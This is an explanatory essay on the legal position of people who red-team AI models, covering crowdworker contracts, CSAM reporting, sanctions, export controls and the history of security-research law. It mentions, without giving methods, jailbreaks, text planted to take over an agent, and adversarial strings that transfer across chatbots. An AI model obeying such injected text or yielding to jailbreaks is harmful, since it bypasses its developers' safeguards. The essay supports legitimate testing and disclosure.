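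AI companies work with the government to test models for nuclear risks largely because their own staff may not be able to tell whether a model's weapon design is right, and an official who told them could be revealing Restricted Data. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal, since 2024. The agency's specialists can question a model in a secure setting and give the company a list of warning signs it is allowed to see, which the company can use to build a filter without learning the secrets behind them.

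An outside researcher can still ask a model nuclear questions with declassified answers and measure how often it refuses. She should avoid asking a weapons scientist to confirm anything more sensitive.

### Paying testers in sanctioned countries

Export controls restrict what a tester may receive, and sanctions can make it illegal to pay him. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most US sanctions. An American company generally can't pay a tester who lives in Iran or North Korea for a report without OFAC's authorization, even if the flaw is harmless and the report contains no technology. The same restriction applies to a tester on OFAC's list of blocked persons, wherever he lives. It still applies if the company pays through a vendor or in cryptocurrency, and a company can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know where the tester lived.

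Under sanctions on a whole country, residence usually matters more than citizenship. An Iranian citizen who has settled in Germany can normally take the bounty if he isn't on the sanctions list.

Congress has limited OFAC's power to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and articles. The company could buy a paper the bounty hunter had already written, but OFAC does not extend this exemption to material that does not yet exist when the parties make the deal, so the company would probably need a license to commission him to find new jailbreaks. He could send a report without asking for money, but the company would still have to consider whether its replies gave him a service or controlled technology.

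### Britain and the European Union

British and EU controls on dual-use technology mainly cover information that leaves the territory and have no general equivalent of the deemed export. If the academic moved to London, she could usually show her Chinese doctoral student a controlled answer in the laboratory without a license, although stricter rules apply if she knows someone intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction. Emailing the same answer to a co-author in Canada, or taking it there on a laptop, would be an export.

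Her research exemption might be weaker, however. SIPRI notes that the international standard generally exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which means work mainly to discover fundamental principles or facts, without a specific practical aim. A study of how to repair a chatbot's safeguards has a practical aim, so it may not qualify even if she publishes everything. In the United States, the exemption depends mainly on whether she is free to publish and intends to.

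British law is no clearer than American law on whether a model's answer is controlled technology. 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property* observes that Britain's export controls and patent secrecy rules date from a time of physical goods and human inventors. A British researcher who obtains a detailed weapon design would also have to consider section 58 of the Terrorism Act, which can apply even if she never shows it to anyone.

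## Crowdworkers who elicit content on instruction

The client and its vendor choose what the crowdworker asks the model, usually assigning the work through a website that offers tasks to freelancers. The crowdworker may be the only person involved who types a forbidden request, and his contract probably leaves him with much of the risk.

### What permission passes down the chain

The companies between the developer and the worker can be hard to tell apart. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* covers the vendor Scale AI, an affiliate called Smart Ecosystem, and worker platforms including Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which retells a Reuters story, reports that more than 900,000 freelancers use Outlier and that its clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google.

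A developer can authorize access to its own model and waive its usage policy. The vendor gets this permission through its contract with the developer, and can pass it on to crowdworkers only if that contract allows outside workers. Appen's *Terms and Conditions* (2021), which another vendor offered its clients, provides that either Appen or a "Contributor" may do the work, and that contributors are independent contractors. A developer that signed these terms could hardly object that a freelancer had used its model.

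Toloka (2026), a Dutch vendor, makes the customer's guidelines for each task part of the worker's contract. If the customer is the model's developer and its guidelines tell the worker to jailbreak the model, the worker has a strong argument that the developer authorized the attack, even if its public terms forbid it.

A client or vendor cannot give a worker permission that it does not have itself. Workers on Meta's "Cannes" project had instructions to test rival companies' chatbots, but those companies had not agreed. A worker may also be unable to check whether the client has permission, because vendors treat their customers' identities as confidential and he may not know whose model he is testing. An honest belief that the client owned the model should count in his favor under both the CFAA and British computer misuse law. That belief is harder to defend if his instructions include opening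 an account with another company under a false name.

### Why an instruction is no defense to a content crime

A computer owner's consent can defeat a computer misuse charge because the offense protects the owner's control over the computer. Laws against sexual images of children protect children and the public, so an AI company cannot waive that protection. Neither American nor British criminal law has a general defense of following a client's orders. American defendants can sometimes rely on permission from a government official authorized to give it, and British ministers can authorize testers once they have made the necessary regulations. A private company cannot give either kind of permission.

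When an offense depends on purpose, the instructions given to a worker are useful evidence. A task sheet can show why he asked for a bomb recipe, which supports both a reasonable excuse under section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 and a denial that he intended violence. If the task involves an illegal image, the sheet can help the prosecution by showing that he knew what he was asking for.

A crowdworker's legal exposure depends heavily on how specific the instructions were. A worker told only to "make the AI behave badly", as in the exercise that Feffer and colleagues quote, may be able to say that an illegal image was an accident, but a worker whose instructions listed sexual images of minors cannot. Assuming that the task was legal because a well-known company was paying for it is rarely a defense, because that is a mistake about the law. A genuine belief that the image showed an adult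 might be a defense, because it is a mistake about the facts.

The people who set the task can be guilty too. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, someone who "commands" or "induces" a federal crime is punishable as if they had committed it. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must know in advance what the crime involves. A manager who approved an instruction sheet asking for illegal images knew what the crime involved. A manager who asked for "unsafe images" and left the details to the vendor may not have known, but if she saw illegal images in the first batch and ordered more, she would struggle to deny knowing what she was ordering.

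A worker who runs a script without knowing what it requests may be innocent even if the person who provided the script is guilty.

An American company can also be criminally liable for what its employees and agents do in the course of their work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. Courts look at the actual relationship as well as the contract, so a vendor may not avoid liability by arguing that its contractors are not its agents.

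### What workers sign

Toloka's terms, in force since January 2026, describe workers as independent contractors who must comply with all applicable laws and obtain, at their own expense, any authorization or license the work requires. Read literally, these terms would require a British worker testing an image generator for child safety to get their own authorization from a minister.

The worker must also indemnify Toloka. If a third party sues over something he produced, he covers Toloka's losses and reasonable legal fees, even if the claimant only alleges that the output broke the law. A red teamer's job is to produce forbidden output, so he could owe money for doing what he was hired to do. The same term might be fair for a worker who copied a photograph without permission. The red teamer could argue that he was following Toloka's instructions, and a court might refuse to make him pay.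 The indemnification section doesn't require Toloka to indemnify him in return.

Another clause forbids him to "state or imply" that he acts on Toloka's behalf or under its direction. If the police questioned him about an image, he would want to tell them who had set the task. The clause would not prevent a court from learning this, but a worker who took the clause seriously might leave out the most important part of his explanation.

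Some of Toloka's terms help workers. Tasks with explicit content are voluntary, and workers can stop one at any time without penalty or turn them off altogether in their settings. But the definition of explicit content ranges from strong language to pornography and doesn't distinguish legal material from illegal. Payment for an abandoned task depends on that task's terms, so workers who stop partway may not be paid for the work they have already done.

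Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid workers from sharing task instructions, saving project material on their own devices, or keeping records of it outside the company's systems. These rules reduce the chance that workers will end up with illegal images on their laptops. They also prevent workers from keeping their own copy of the task sheet, which would show what the client asked for. Workers could lose access to the original if Outlier closed their accounts.

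Outlier may have a very detailed record of what he did. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four EU countries alleging that Scale AI illegally monitors Outlier workers. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. A worker in the EU can generally request a copy of his personal data, which might help him reconstruct his instructions.

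Other vendors' terms are similar. DeleteMe's *Is Outlier AI a Scam?* reports that Outlier's terms make workers pay its legal costs if their work leads to claims, and send disputes with American workers to arbitration. TELUS Digital's *Contributor Services Agreement* treats everything contractors create under it as confidential, which would include any harmful answers they elicit. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* makes workers responsible for complying with the law and gives ownership of their work to the requester, the customer who posted the task.

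Public red-teaming contests can have a much shorter chain of permission, because developers authorize entrants through the contest itself. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, about 2,200 people attacked language models from eight companies that had agreed to take part. The permission in such contests normally covers only the listed models, on the contest's own system, while the contest is running. An entrant who tries the same jailbreak on her personal account is subject to the ordinary terms of service. Contest organizers, like clients, cannot authorize illegal images, so their rules should explicitly exclude them.

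### When illegal material appears on the screen

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* explains that companies don't have to search for CSAM. Once they actually know of it, they must report it as soon as reasonably possible and preserve it for a year. A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 the first time, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users.

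NCMEC accepts reports of AI-generated material, and its form has a category for it. But companies are not required to report everything that is illegal. The reporting statute doesn't list section 1466A, so a company may not have to report an obscene cartoon of a fictional child.

The duty to report falls on the company that provides the service, not on the individual worker. An AI company with a public chatbot will usually treat itself as covered. It is less clear whether a labeling vendor is covered, because that depends on whether it offers communication, storage or processing services of the kind the law describes. The AI company should therefore require the vendor to forward workers' reports immediately. Otherwise a report could sit in the vendor's support queue without reaching the company that has the duty and can fix the model.

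Workers can encounter this material without being asked to elicit it. In September 2025 Business Insider published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of them described sexually explicit content, including requests for AI-generated CSAM, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025). Business Insider's *Behind Grok's Sexy Settings, Workers Review Explicit and Disturbing Content* reports that some had encountered AI-generated CSAM as well as requests for it. The journalists did not survey a random sample, so the figures don't show how common the experience was.

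xAI does not appear to have answered the workers' accounts publicly. Particle.news' *xAI Workers Describe Exposure to Explicit Material and AI-Generated CSAM* adds that, according to NCMEC, xAI filed no reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024. That would not prove that xAI broke the law. It would have had to know of reportable material that year, and the workers may have been describing 2025.

These workers were in a different legal position from the crowdworker. Someone who reviews users' conversations and comes across an illegal image has not produced it, and a written request for an image is not itself an image. But a reviewer who saves a copy to show a supervisor may be guilty of possession, so vendors need to tell workers what to do before the work begins. Toloka tells them to tick a box on the task page or use a feedback form, which is a start but doesn't tell them how to handle the file.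 A fuller set of instructions would be:

1. Stop the task, and do not try to produce the result again.
2. Do not save, photograph or forward the image, or show it to a colleague.
3. Write down the task number, the time and a brief description in words.
4. Report it through the channel the vendor has named, and ask for written confirmation.
5. If the vendor doesn't respond promptly, go to the police or a national hotline. In the United States, NCMEC also takes reports from the public.

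The note in step 3 could breach a rule like Outlier's against keeping outside records, but without the note a worker may be unable to prove that he reported anything. If an image has already reached his own computer, the federal defense for possessing one or two images requires him to destroy them or report them to a law enforcement agency, so telling the vendor is not enough.

A crowdworker who deliberately elicited a prohibited image should speak to a lawyer before reporting it, because the report could be used as a confession.

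### Claims for psychological injury

Workers have also sued the companies that gave them disturbing tasks. On January 17, 2025, contractors filed a class action in federal court in California against Scale AI, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier. They allege that the companies did not properly disclose what the work involved, ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*).

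In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, workers are suing for negligence and under California's law on unfair business practices. Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* describes their claims of post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety after repeated exposure to topics such as suicide and child sexual assault. Some workers allegedly had to converse with a model for hours while it generated follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. Scale has disputed the claims. The case still appears to be pending, with no published decision on whether the companies are liable.

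To win a negligence claim, the workers must show that the companies owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. The companies might argue that the workers chose the tasks and could have stopped. That argument would be stronger if a worker had received a clear warning and could refuse tasks without losing later work. Causation may be difficult to prove for workers who took disturbing tasks from several platforms or who were already ill.

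Whether crowdworkers can sue over injuries from their work depends partly on whether they are employees or contractors. In California, workers' compensation insurance normally pays employees for injuries at work without proof of fault, but in exchange they generally can't sue their employer for negligence. Contractors can sue but don't have this insurance. If a company wrongly treated its employees as contractors and so bought no insurance for them, they may be able to sue, and the law presumes that the employer was negligent.

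A separate case, *McKinney v. Scale AI*, concerned whether the workers were employees or contractors. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* explains that California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: it does not control the work, the work is outside its usual business, and the worker has an independent business of the same kind. McKinney alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay if tasks ran too long. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to people who had worked for it in California, and a court has preliminarily approved the settlement. Because the case settled, no court decided the workers' status, but other vendors now have a reason not to rely on calling workers "contractors" in their terms.

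Content moderators brought similar injury claims earlier. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, many of whom worked for vendors. In March 2022 two moderators hired by the vendor Telus to review TikTok videos sued TikTok. A judge sent one of them to arbitration because of an agreement she had signed with Telus, according to Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*. The other settled on undisclosed terms in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025).

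An AI tester could face the same obstacle. Toloka's customers can also enforce its arbitration clause for American workers, so a developer could use the clause to keep a worker's claim out of court even if it never signed a contract with that worker. Workers elsewhere may have a better chance in their own countries' courts. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed moderators who had worked for a vendor in Nairobi to pursue Meta in the Kenyan courts.

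### Whether a confidentiality clause can stop a report

Toloka's confidentiality clause continues to bind workers for at least five years after they close their accounts. It exempts information that workers are legally required to give public agencies on request. Read literally, the exemption does not cover a worker who goes to the police on his own initiative. The arbitration section states that nothing in it prevents reports to law enforcement, but that section applies only to American workers and does not mention the confidentiality clause.

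Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that would conceal a crime. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects contractors from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Another federal law makes it a crime to harm someone's livelihood in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. A report to the police or the FBI fits the wording of both laws better than a report to NCMEC, which is a private nonprofit.

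The worker should disclose only what the police need and should not attach the image to an email. Giving the whole task sheet to a newspaper is much riskier because these protections do not cover disclosures to the press.

Reporting a danger that is not a crime is harder. If a worker discovers that a model readily gives detailed help with biological weapons and the vendor ignores him, he may have no violation of law to report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that most American protections for private-sector workers apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's SB 53 covers warnings about AI safety only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects only certain employees, so a crowdworker who is genuinely a contractor is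 not covered.

A proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Senators offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues report that it would protect contractors as well as employees, though it was still a proposal when they wrote in August. British law already voids a confidentiality clause to the extent that it would stop a "worker" from properly reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. The term "worker" covers more people than "employee" but may not cover someone who really runs their own business.

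A vendor may be able to silence a worker without suing him, by no longer offering him tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker in India who was waiting for about $20 to $30 when the company accused him of breaching its policy and suspended him. He said he never got a proper reply or any pay. His case did not involve whistleblowing, but a worker who had spoken up would find it hard to prove that a suspension like this was retaliation.

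Federal law protects American employees who act together over working conditions, but it does not protect independent contractors who do the same. In August 2026 someone filed a charge accusing Scale AI of retaliating against such activity, and the National Labor Relations Board's case page, *Scale AI* (2026), lists the charge as open.

### Employee, contractor or volunteer

If the crowdworker had been the AI company's employee, or had entered a contest for fun, deliberately making the illegal images would still have been a crime. His status mainly affects who pays when something goes wrong:

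| | Employee in California | Contractor on a platform | Volunteer in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to attack the model | Comes from the employer, within the assigned task | Comes from the client, if each contract passes it on | Comes from the contest rules, for listed models |
| Costs if a third party sues | The employer must often cover them | The worker may have to cover the platform's costs | Depend on the contest rules |
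| Psychological injury | Workers' compensation | A negligence claim, perhaps in arbitration | A negligence claim, unless a valid waiver blocks it |
| Retaliation for reporting a crime | Protected by federal and state law | Less protection, depending on the law and the worker's true status | Little protection, but usually no income to lose |

Unlike Toloka's indemnity, section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires an employer to cover an employee's necessary losses from following its directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. An employee could therefore recover some of his costs if he trusted a plausible assurance from the legal department, but not if he knew that the images were illegal. Reimbursement also does not protect an employee from imprisonment.

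The crowdworker lives abroad and his contract is with the vendor, so he probably can't use section 2802. His local police can reach him more easily than they can reach the American client. The client might never face charges in his country, even though it chose the images and he earned a few dollars for each.

The crowdworker should have declined the task and kept a written record of his refusal. Now that he has made and submitted the images, he should stop work and see a criminal lawyer where he lives before he does anything with the files. Keeping them prolongs his possession, but if he deletes them when he expects an investigation, prosecutors may accuse him of destroying evidence.

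## How the law came to tolerate security research

Twenty-five years ago, people who looked for flaws in software had about as little legal protection as AI testers have now. Companies threatened to sue them for describing what they found, and prosecutors charged a few of them. Many companies now invite outsiders to attack their systems, and federal prosecutors have instructions not to charge researchers who act in good faith. Campaigners for AI testers hope for a similar change, but the earlier one may have depended on features of conventional software that AI models lack.

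### From Felten to the Iowa courthouse

In September 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove hidden watermarks that it planned to use against piracy. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported defeating four of them. They gave up any claim to the prize, which required secrecy, so that they could publish. In April 2001 a recording industry executive warned Felten that the contest rules did not permit publication, and that the paper could expose the team to claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which contains Section 1201. The researchers withdrew the paper from a conference and asked a court to declare that they could publish. The industry then said it had never intended to sue, and they presented the paper in August. The judge dismissed their case because he saw no live dispute. The episode taught researchers that permission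 to attack a system may not include permission to describe the attack. The same is true of AI red-teaming contests.

In July 2001, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at DEF CON about weaknesses in e-book security. He had helped write a program, sold by his employer ElcomSoft, that removed the copying restrictions from Adobe's e-books. Adobe had complained to the FBI, but after protests it called for his release. The prosecution continued anyway, so a company that reports a researcher can't count on being able to stop the case later. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody, and prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. In 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft.

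The case concerned a commercial product, but it also frightened researchers who weren't selling anything. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had broken a video encryption system but would not publish the details, because he sometimes traveled to the United States.

In 2005 Michael Lynn, who worked for Internet Security Systems, planned to show at the Black Hat conference how an attacker could take over Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used. Cisco and his employer canceled the talk, and Cisco had the pages about it torn out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and spoke anyway. Both companies sued him, and he settled by promising not to repeat the talk. The dispute brought the flaw far more publicity than a technical talk usually gets, which gave other companies a reason to treat researchers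 better.

In 2008, Boston's transit authority went to court to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at a conference. A judge ordered them to keep quiet for ten days. By then attendees already had the slides, and the authority had put the students' confidential report in the public court record. A second judge refused to extend the order, and the students later agreed to help the authority improve its system.

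Andrew Auernheimer was a much less sympathetic defendant, an internet troll who wanted publicity. In 2010 his associate Daniel Spitler found that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the right serial number. Spitler wrote a script that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer of identity fraud and conspiracy to violate the CFAA, and he received 41 months in prison. In 2014 the Third Circuit threw out the conviction because the case had no real connection to New Jersey. The court noted that it had seen no evidence that the men got past a password or other code-based barrier, but did not decide whether they had committed a crime. Researchers still did not know how much data they could safely take to prove a flaw existed.

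In Iowa, two security testers, De Mercurio and Wynn, went to jail although a state body had hired them. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they write that the state's court administration asked them to attack its computers and try to enter five buildings, including after hours. One night in September 2019, they set off an alarm at the Dallas County courthouse and waited for the police. Six officers checked their authorization and told them they were free to go, but the sheriff then arrived and arrested them. They faced felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison, and they say the sheriff did not tell the magistrate that the state had hired them.

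Prosecutors had reduced the charges by the following month, according to Dark Reading's *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped*, and eventually dismissed them. KHAK's *Charges Dropped in Iowa Courthouse Break-ins* attributes the case to a "simple miscommunication". In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026), blames a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts and says the courts distanced themselves from the men they had hired. In January 2026 the county and the sheriff agreed to pay the two men $600,000.

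De Mercurio and Wynn consider the settlement proof that they had authorization, though a settlement does not decide that question. They also report that Iowa later restricted this kind of testing. A signed contract is of limited use to a tester if the police don't accept that the client had the right to sign it.

Few of these disputes produced a ruling that later researchers could rely on. Most of the protection came from companies and government departments that changed their own practices.

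### Policies that authorize research

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public statement of how outsiders should report flaws and what testing the company allows. It works because most CFAA offenses require access without authorization, and the company can give that authorization in advance. IBM's policy (2025) declares good-faith security research authorized, waives any conflicting terms and promises not to take legal action. If somebody else sues the researcher, IBM will make its authorization known, but it doesn't offer to cover the researcher's legal fees.

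In return, she may exploit a flaw only as far as she needs to confirm it, and must then stop and tell IBM. She must not copy data out or move on to other systems. Under these rules Spitler could have tried a serial number or two but not collected 114,000 addresses. She must also give IBM a reasonable time to fix the problem before she publishes. IBM decides what is reasonable, and recommends that she wait until at least 30 days after the fix is available.

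HackerOne, which offers its customers a standard policy, recommends that companies' discretion be limited. It says protection should start when the research begins, not when the researcher submits a report and accepts the terms. The company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their 2024 policies, and it should not withdraw protection afterwards. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices, but this doesn't settle what happens if they disagree about those too.

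The policy also cannot bind anyone else. Woolslayer (2025), who works for HackerOne, points out in *A Safer Future for Security Research* that researchers remain exposed to parties outside the program, which might include a prosecutor or another company whose software runs on the same system.

### Bounties and the Pentagon

A bug bounty offers researchers payment as well as permission. Netscape started one for its web browser in 1995, and large technology companies followed from about 2010. A bounty usually covers only listed systems and kinds of flaw, and it may require the researcher to keep her findings confidential. She should therefore do as Felten's team did and check whether she can publish before accepting any money.

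The US government ran its first bounty program, Hack the Pentagon, in the spring of 2016. More than 1,400 people registered to attack a few public Defense Department websites for about a month, and they found 138 valid flaws. The program cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the hackers. The defense secretary estimated that hiring a company for the same work would have cost over $1 million. Later that year the department published a policy that let anyone report flaws in its public websites without registering. In 2020 the government ordered most civilian agencies to adopt similar policies, which made it much harder to argue that only criminals attack systems they don't own.

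A company can't use a bounty to make an earlier break-in legal. In 2016 two hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through its bounty program and had them sign a confidentiality agreement. A jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction and rejected his argument that the agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact. AI testers should likewise get permission before they begin, even if they expect the developer to be grateful.

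### The copyright exemptions

Disclosure policies did little for people who studied products in their own homes. A researcher who bought a car and wanted to examine its software might have to bypass encryption, which Section 1201 prohibits. Congress included an exception for security testing when it passed the law in 1998, but the exception had narrow conditions, including permission from the system's owner.

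In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, acting on the Copyright Office's advice, granted a temporary exemption for good-faith research on consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical devices. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully and work in a controlled setting designed to avoid harm. In 2018 the Librarian removed the device limits and the controlled-setting requirement. Until 2021 the research also had to comply with every other applicable law, so a researcher who violated the CFAA could lose her copyright exemption too. The present version drops that condition, but the exemption is still no defense under other laws.

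The exemption allows researchers to bypass digital locks themselves, but it does not let anyone sell or distribute tools for doing so. Supporters must ask for its renewal every three years. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to recommend a separate exemption for AI research, which suggests that each new field has to make its case from the beginning.

### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy is section 9-48.000 of its manual for prosecutors. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000* borrows its definition of good faith from the Copyright Office's 2021 review. To qualify, a researcher must meet all of these conditions:

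- She accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.
- She works in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
- She uses what she learns primarily to make that class of device, machine or online service, or the people who use it, safer.

Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. The definition doesn't rule out payment, so the bounty hunter could qualify if he tested only his own agent. He would struggle to qualify after planting text that took over a stranger's agent, because he did not design that test to avoid harm.

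Another part of the policy may help the academic more. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a service that is open to the public, including one with paid registration, if no human has to approve the account. Most chatbots fit that description. Such a charge also requires that the computer be divided into areas by code or configuration, and that the accused entered an area that was closed to her unconditionally. A safety filter does not obviously create such an area, under the policy or under *Van Buren*.

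If the company sends the researcher a clear written demand to stop, the department will treat her as unauthorized once she has received and understood it. A prosecutor should still decline the case if the evidence shows good-faith research.

Federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before they charge anyone under the CFAA. If the section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the deputy attorney general's office to bring it. A researcher's lawyer can therefore try to persuade the section's specialists as well as the local prosecutor.

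The Justice Department's CFAA charging policy gives a researcher no right that she can enforce in court, so a judge can convict her even if the prosecutor ignored it. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy has no effect on civil CFAA claims, and doubts how far it changed the department's practice. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, so it would not have helped the Iowa testers, who faced state charges for entering a building. It covers only the CFAA, so it does not protect a tester from charges under other laws for eliciting illegal images or exporting weapon instructions.

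### Belgium, Portugal and Britain

Unlike the American policy, a statute gives researchers a rule that courts must apply. Belgium has had a statute protecting security researchers since February 2023 and revised it in 2024. Researchers may look for flaws in an organization's systems without its consent if they mean no harm and do only what is necessary and proportionate. They must send a first report to the organization and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of finding a flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. They also need the center's agreement before they publish. Researchers who want to publicly criticize a company that is slow to act may find that condition hard to accept.

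Portugal published its own exemption in December 2025 as part of a cybersecurity law. *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity* (Cruz Santos, 2026) gives the law's effective date as April 3, 2026. According to Woolslayer, researchers must report a flaw immediately to the system's owner, to whoever is responsible for the data, and to the national authority. They may not install malware, trick staff into revealing passwords or overload the system. Within 10 days after the owner fixes the flaw, they must delete any data they obtained.

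Portugal's limits on financial gain matter to bounty hunters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that researchers must not act for economic advantage, while Woolslayer describes the ban as one on *improper* financial gain. The law allows normal professional pay, but it is less clear that this covers a freelancer who hopes for a reward from a company that never offered one.

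Britain has promised a defense for security researchers but does not have one yet. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defense to the Computer Misuse Act that would protect researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). The campaign is a coalition that has lobbied for the change since 2020. The government now expects to include the defense in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

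People briefed on the plans told The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* in May 2026 how narrow the defense might be. This is how their account compares with the two laws already in force:

| | Belgium | Portugal | Britain, as sources described the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who means no harm | Anyone who seeks no improper gain | British nationals with a particular professional accreditation |
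| Permitted testing | What is necessary and proportionate | Proportionate methods, with some techniques banned | Scanning systems connected to the internet |
| After finding a flaw | Report it within 24 hours | Report it immediately | Stop at once, without confirming that it is real |

Only about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry hold the accreditation. They would also have to do the tests themselves, so a senior researcher could not direct a junior one. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objected that such rules would "criminalise the individual, not the act". This account comes mostly from unnamed sources, and the Home Office told The Record that it was still refining its proposal.

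Ministers worry that criminals would exploit a broader defense. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, published by Parallel Parliament, one speaker warned of a "perverse incentive" that would let people with malevolent intent escape punishment. The industry responds, according to The Record, that none of five countries with less restrictive laws, including Belgium and the United States, has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from people who want the change, and a lack of reported difficulty is weak evidence that there was none.

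Researchers in Germany, one of the five, are not satisfied either. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), which the country's informatics society published in August 2026, recommends changes to German law.

The British reforms would also give the police new powers. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) describes planned orders that could restrict a suspected hacker's activities before there is enough evidence to prosecute. The police expect the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. If the defense keeps to the same timetable, researchers will wait at least another year for it.

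### When the flaw is in a model

Under disclosure policies, the researcher agrees to keep quiet while the company repairs the flaw. A software company can usually correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works, but an AI company may train its model to refuse a particular jailbreak and then find that a reworded version succeeds. If the tester had to wait until 30 days after the fix, as IBM recommends, she might never be able to publish. Without a fix, Portugal's 10-day deadline for deleting data would also never start, so she would never have to delete it.

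Software flaws also persist. Programmers have been repairing SQL injection flaws for over 25 years and still create new ones, and many devices never receive the available patches. When companies were slow to fix flaws, researchers set their own deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the company responsible 90 days to release a fix, and may then publish details of the flaw even if no fix is available.

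AI testers could adopt a fixed deadline too. The developer could use the time to improve its filters and watch for people trying the attack. But the jailbreak may still work after the deadline, and it will certainly work on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The tester therefore has a stronger reason than a software researcher to leave the working prompt out of her paper.

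The evidence poses a greater legal problem. Someone who reports a software flaw can normally keep the report and the code that demonstrates it, but an AI tester may commit an offense by possessing evidence such as a sexual image of a child or, in Britain, a usable bomb recipe. Security researchers sometimes come across material they shouldn't keep, such as medical records, and IBM's policy requires them to stop, notify the company and show the data to no one else. An AI tester could follow the same rule for text.

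For illegal images, the rule applies too late, because making the first one is already a crime. The history of software security research offers little guidance here, since disclosure policies and bounties rely on a company's permission, and testing for these images requires permission from the state.

Software researchers can usually tell whose flaw they have found, but an attack on one company's AI model may also work on others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that strings of symbols designed to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models also worked, to varying degrees, on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A tester who reports such an attack to only one company leaves the others exposed. To check which others are affected, she would have to attack each of them, and she would need each company's permission to do so.

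The security industry has dealt with flaws that affect many companies at once because they use the same code. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption program that a large share of the world's websites used. In cases like this, coordination centers take a report from one researcher, warn the affected companies privately and agree on a date for publication. AI companies could use the same arrangement, but they would also have to agree to let the researcher test all their models, because there is no shared public code in which she can inspect the flaw.

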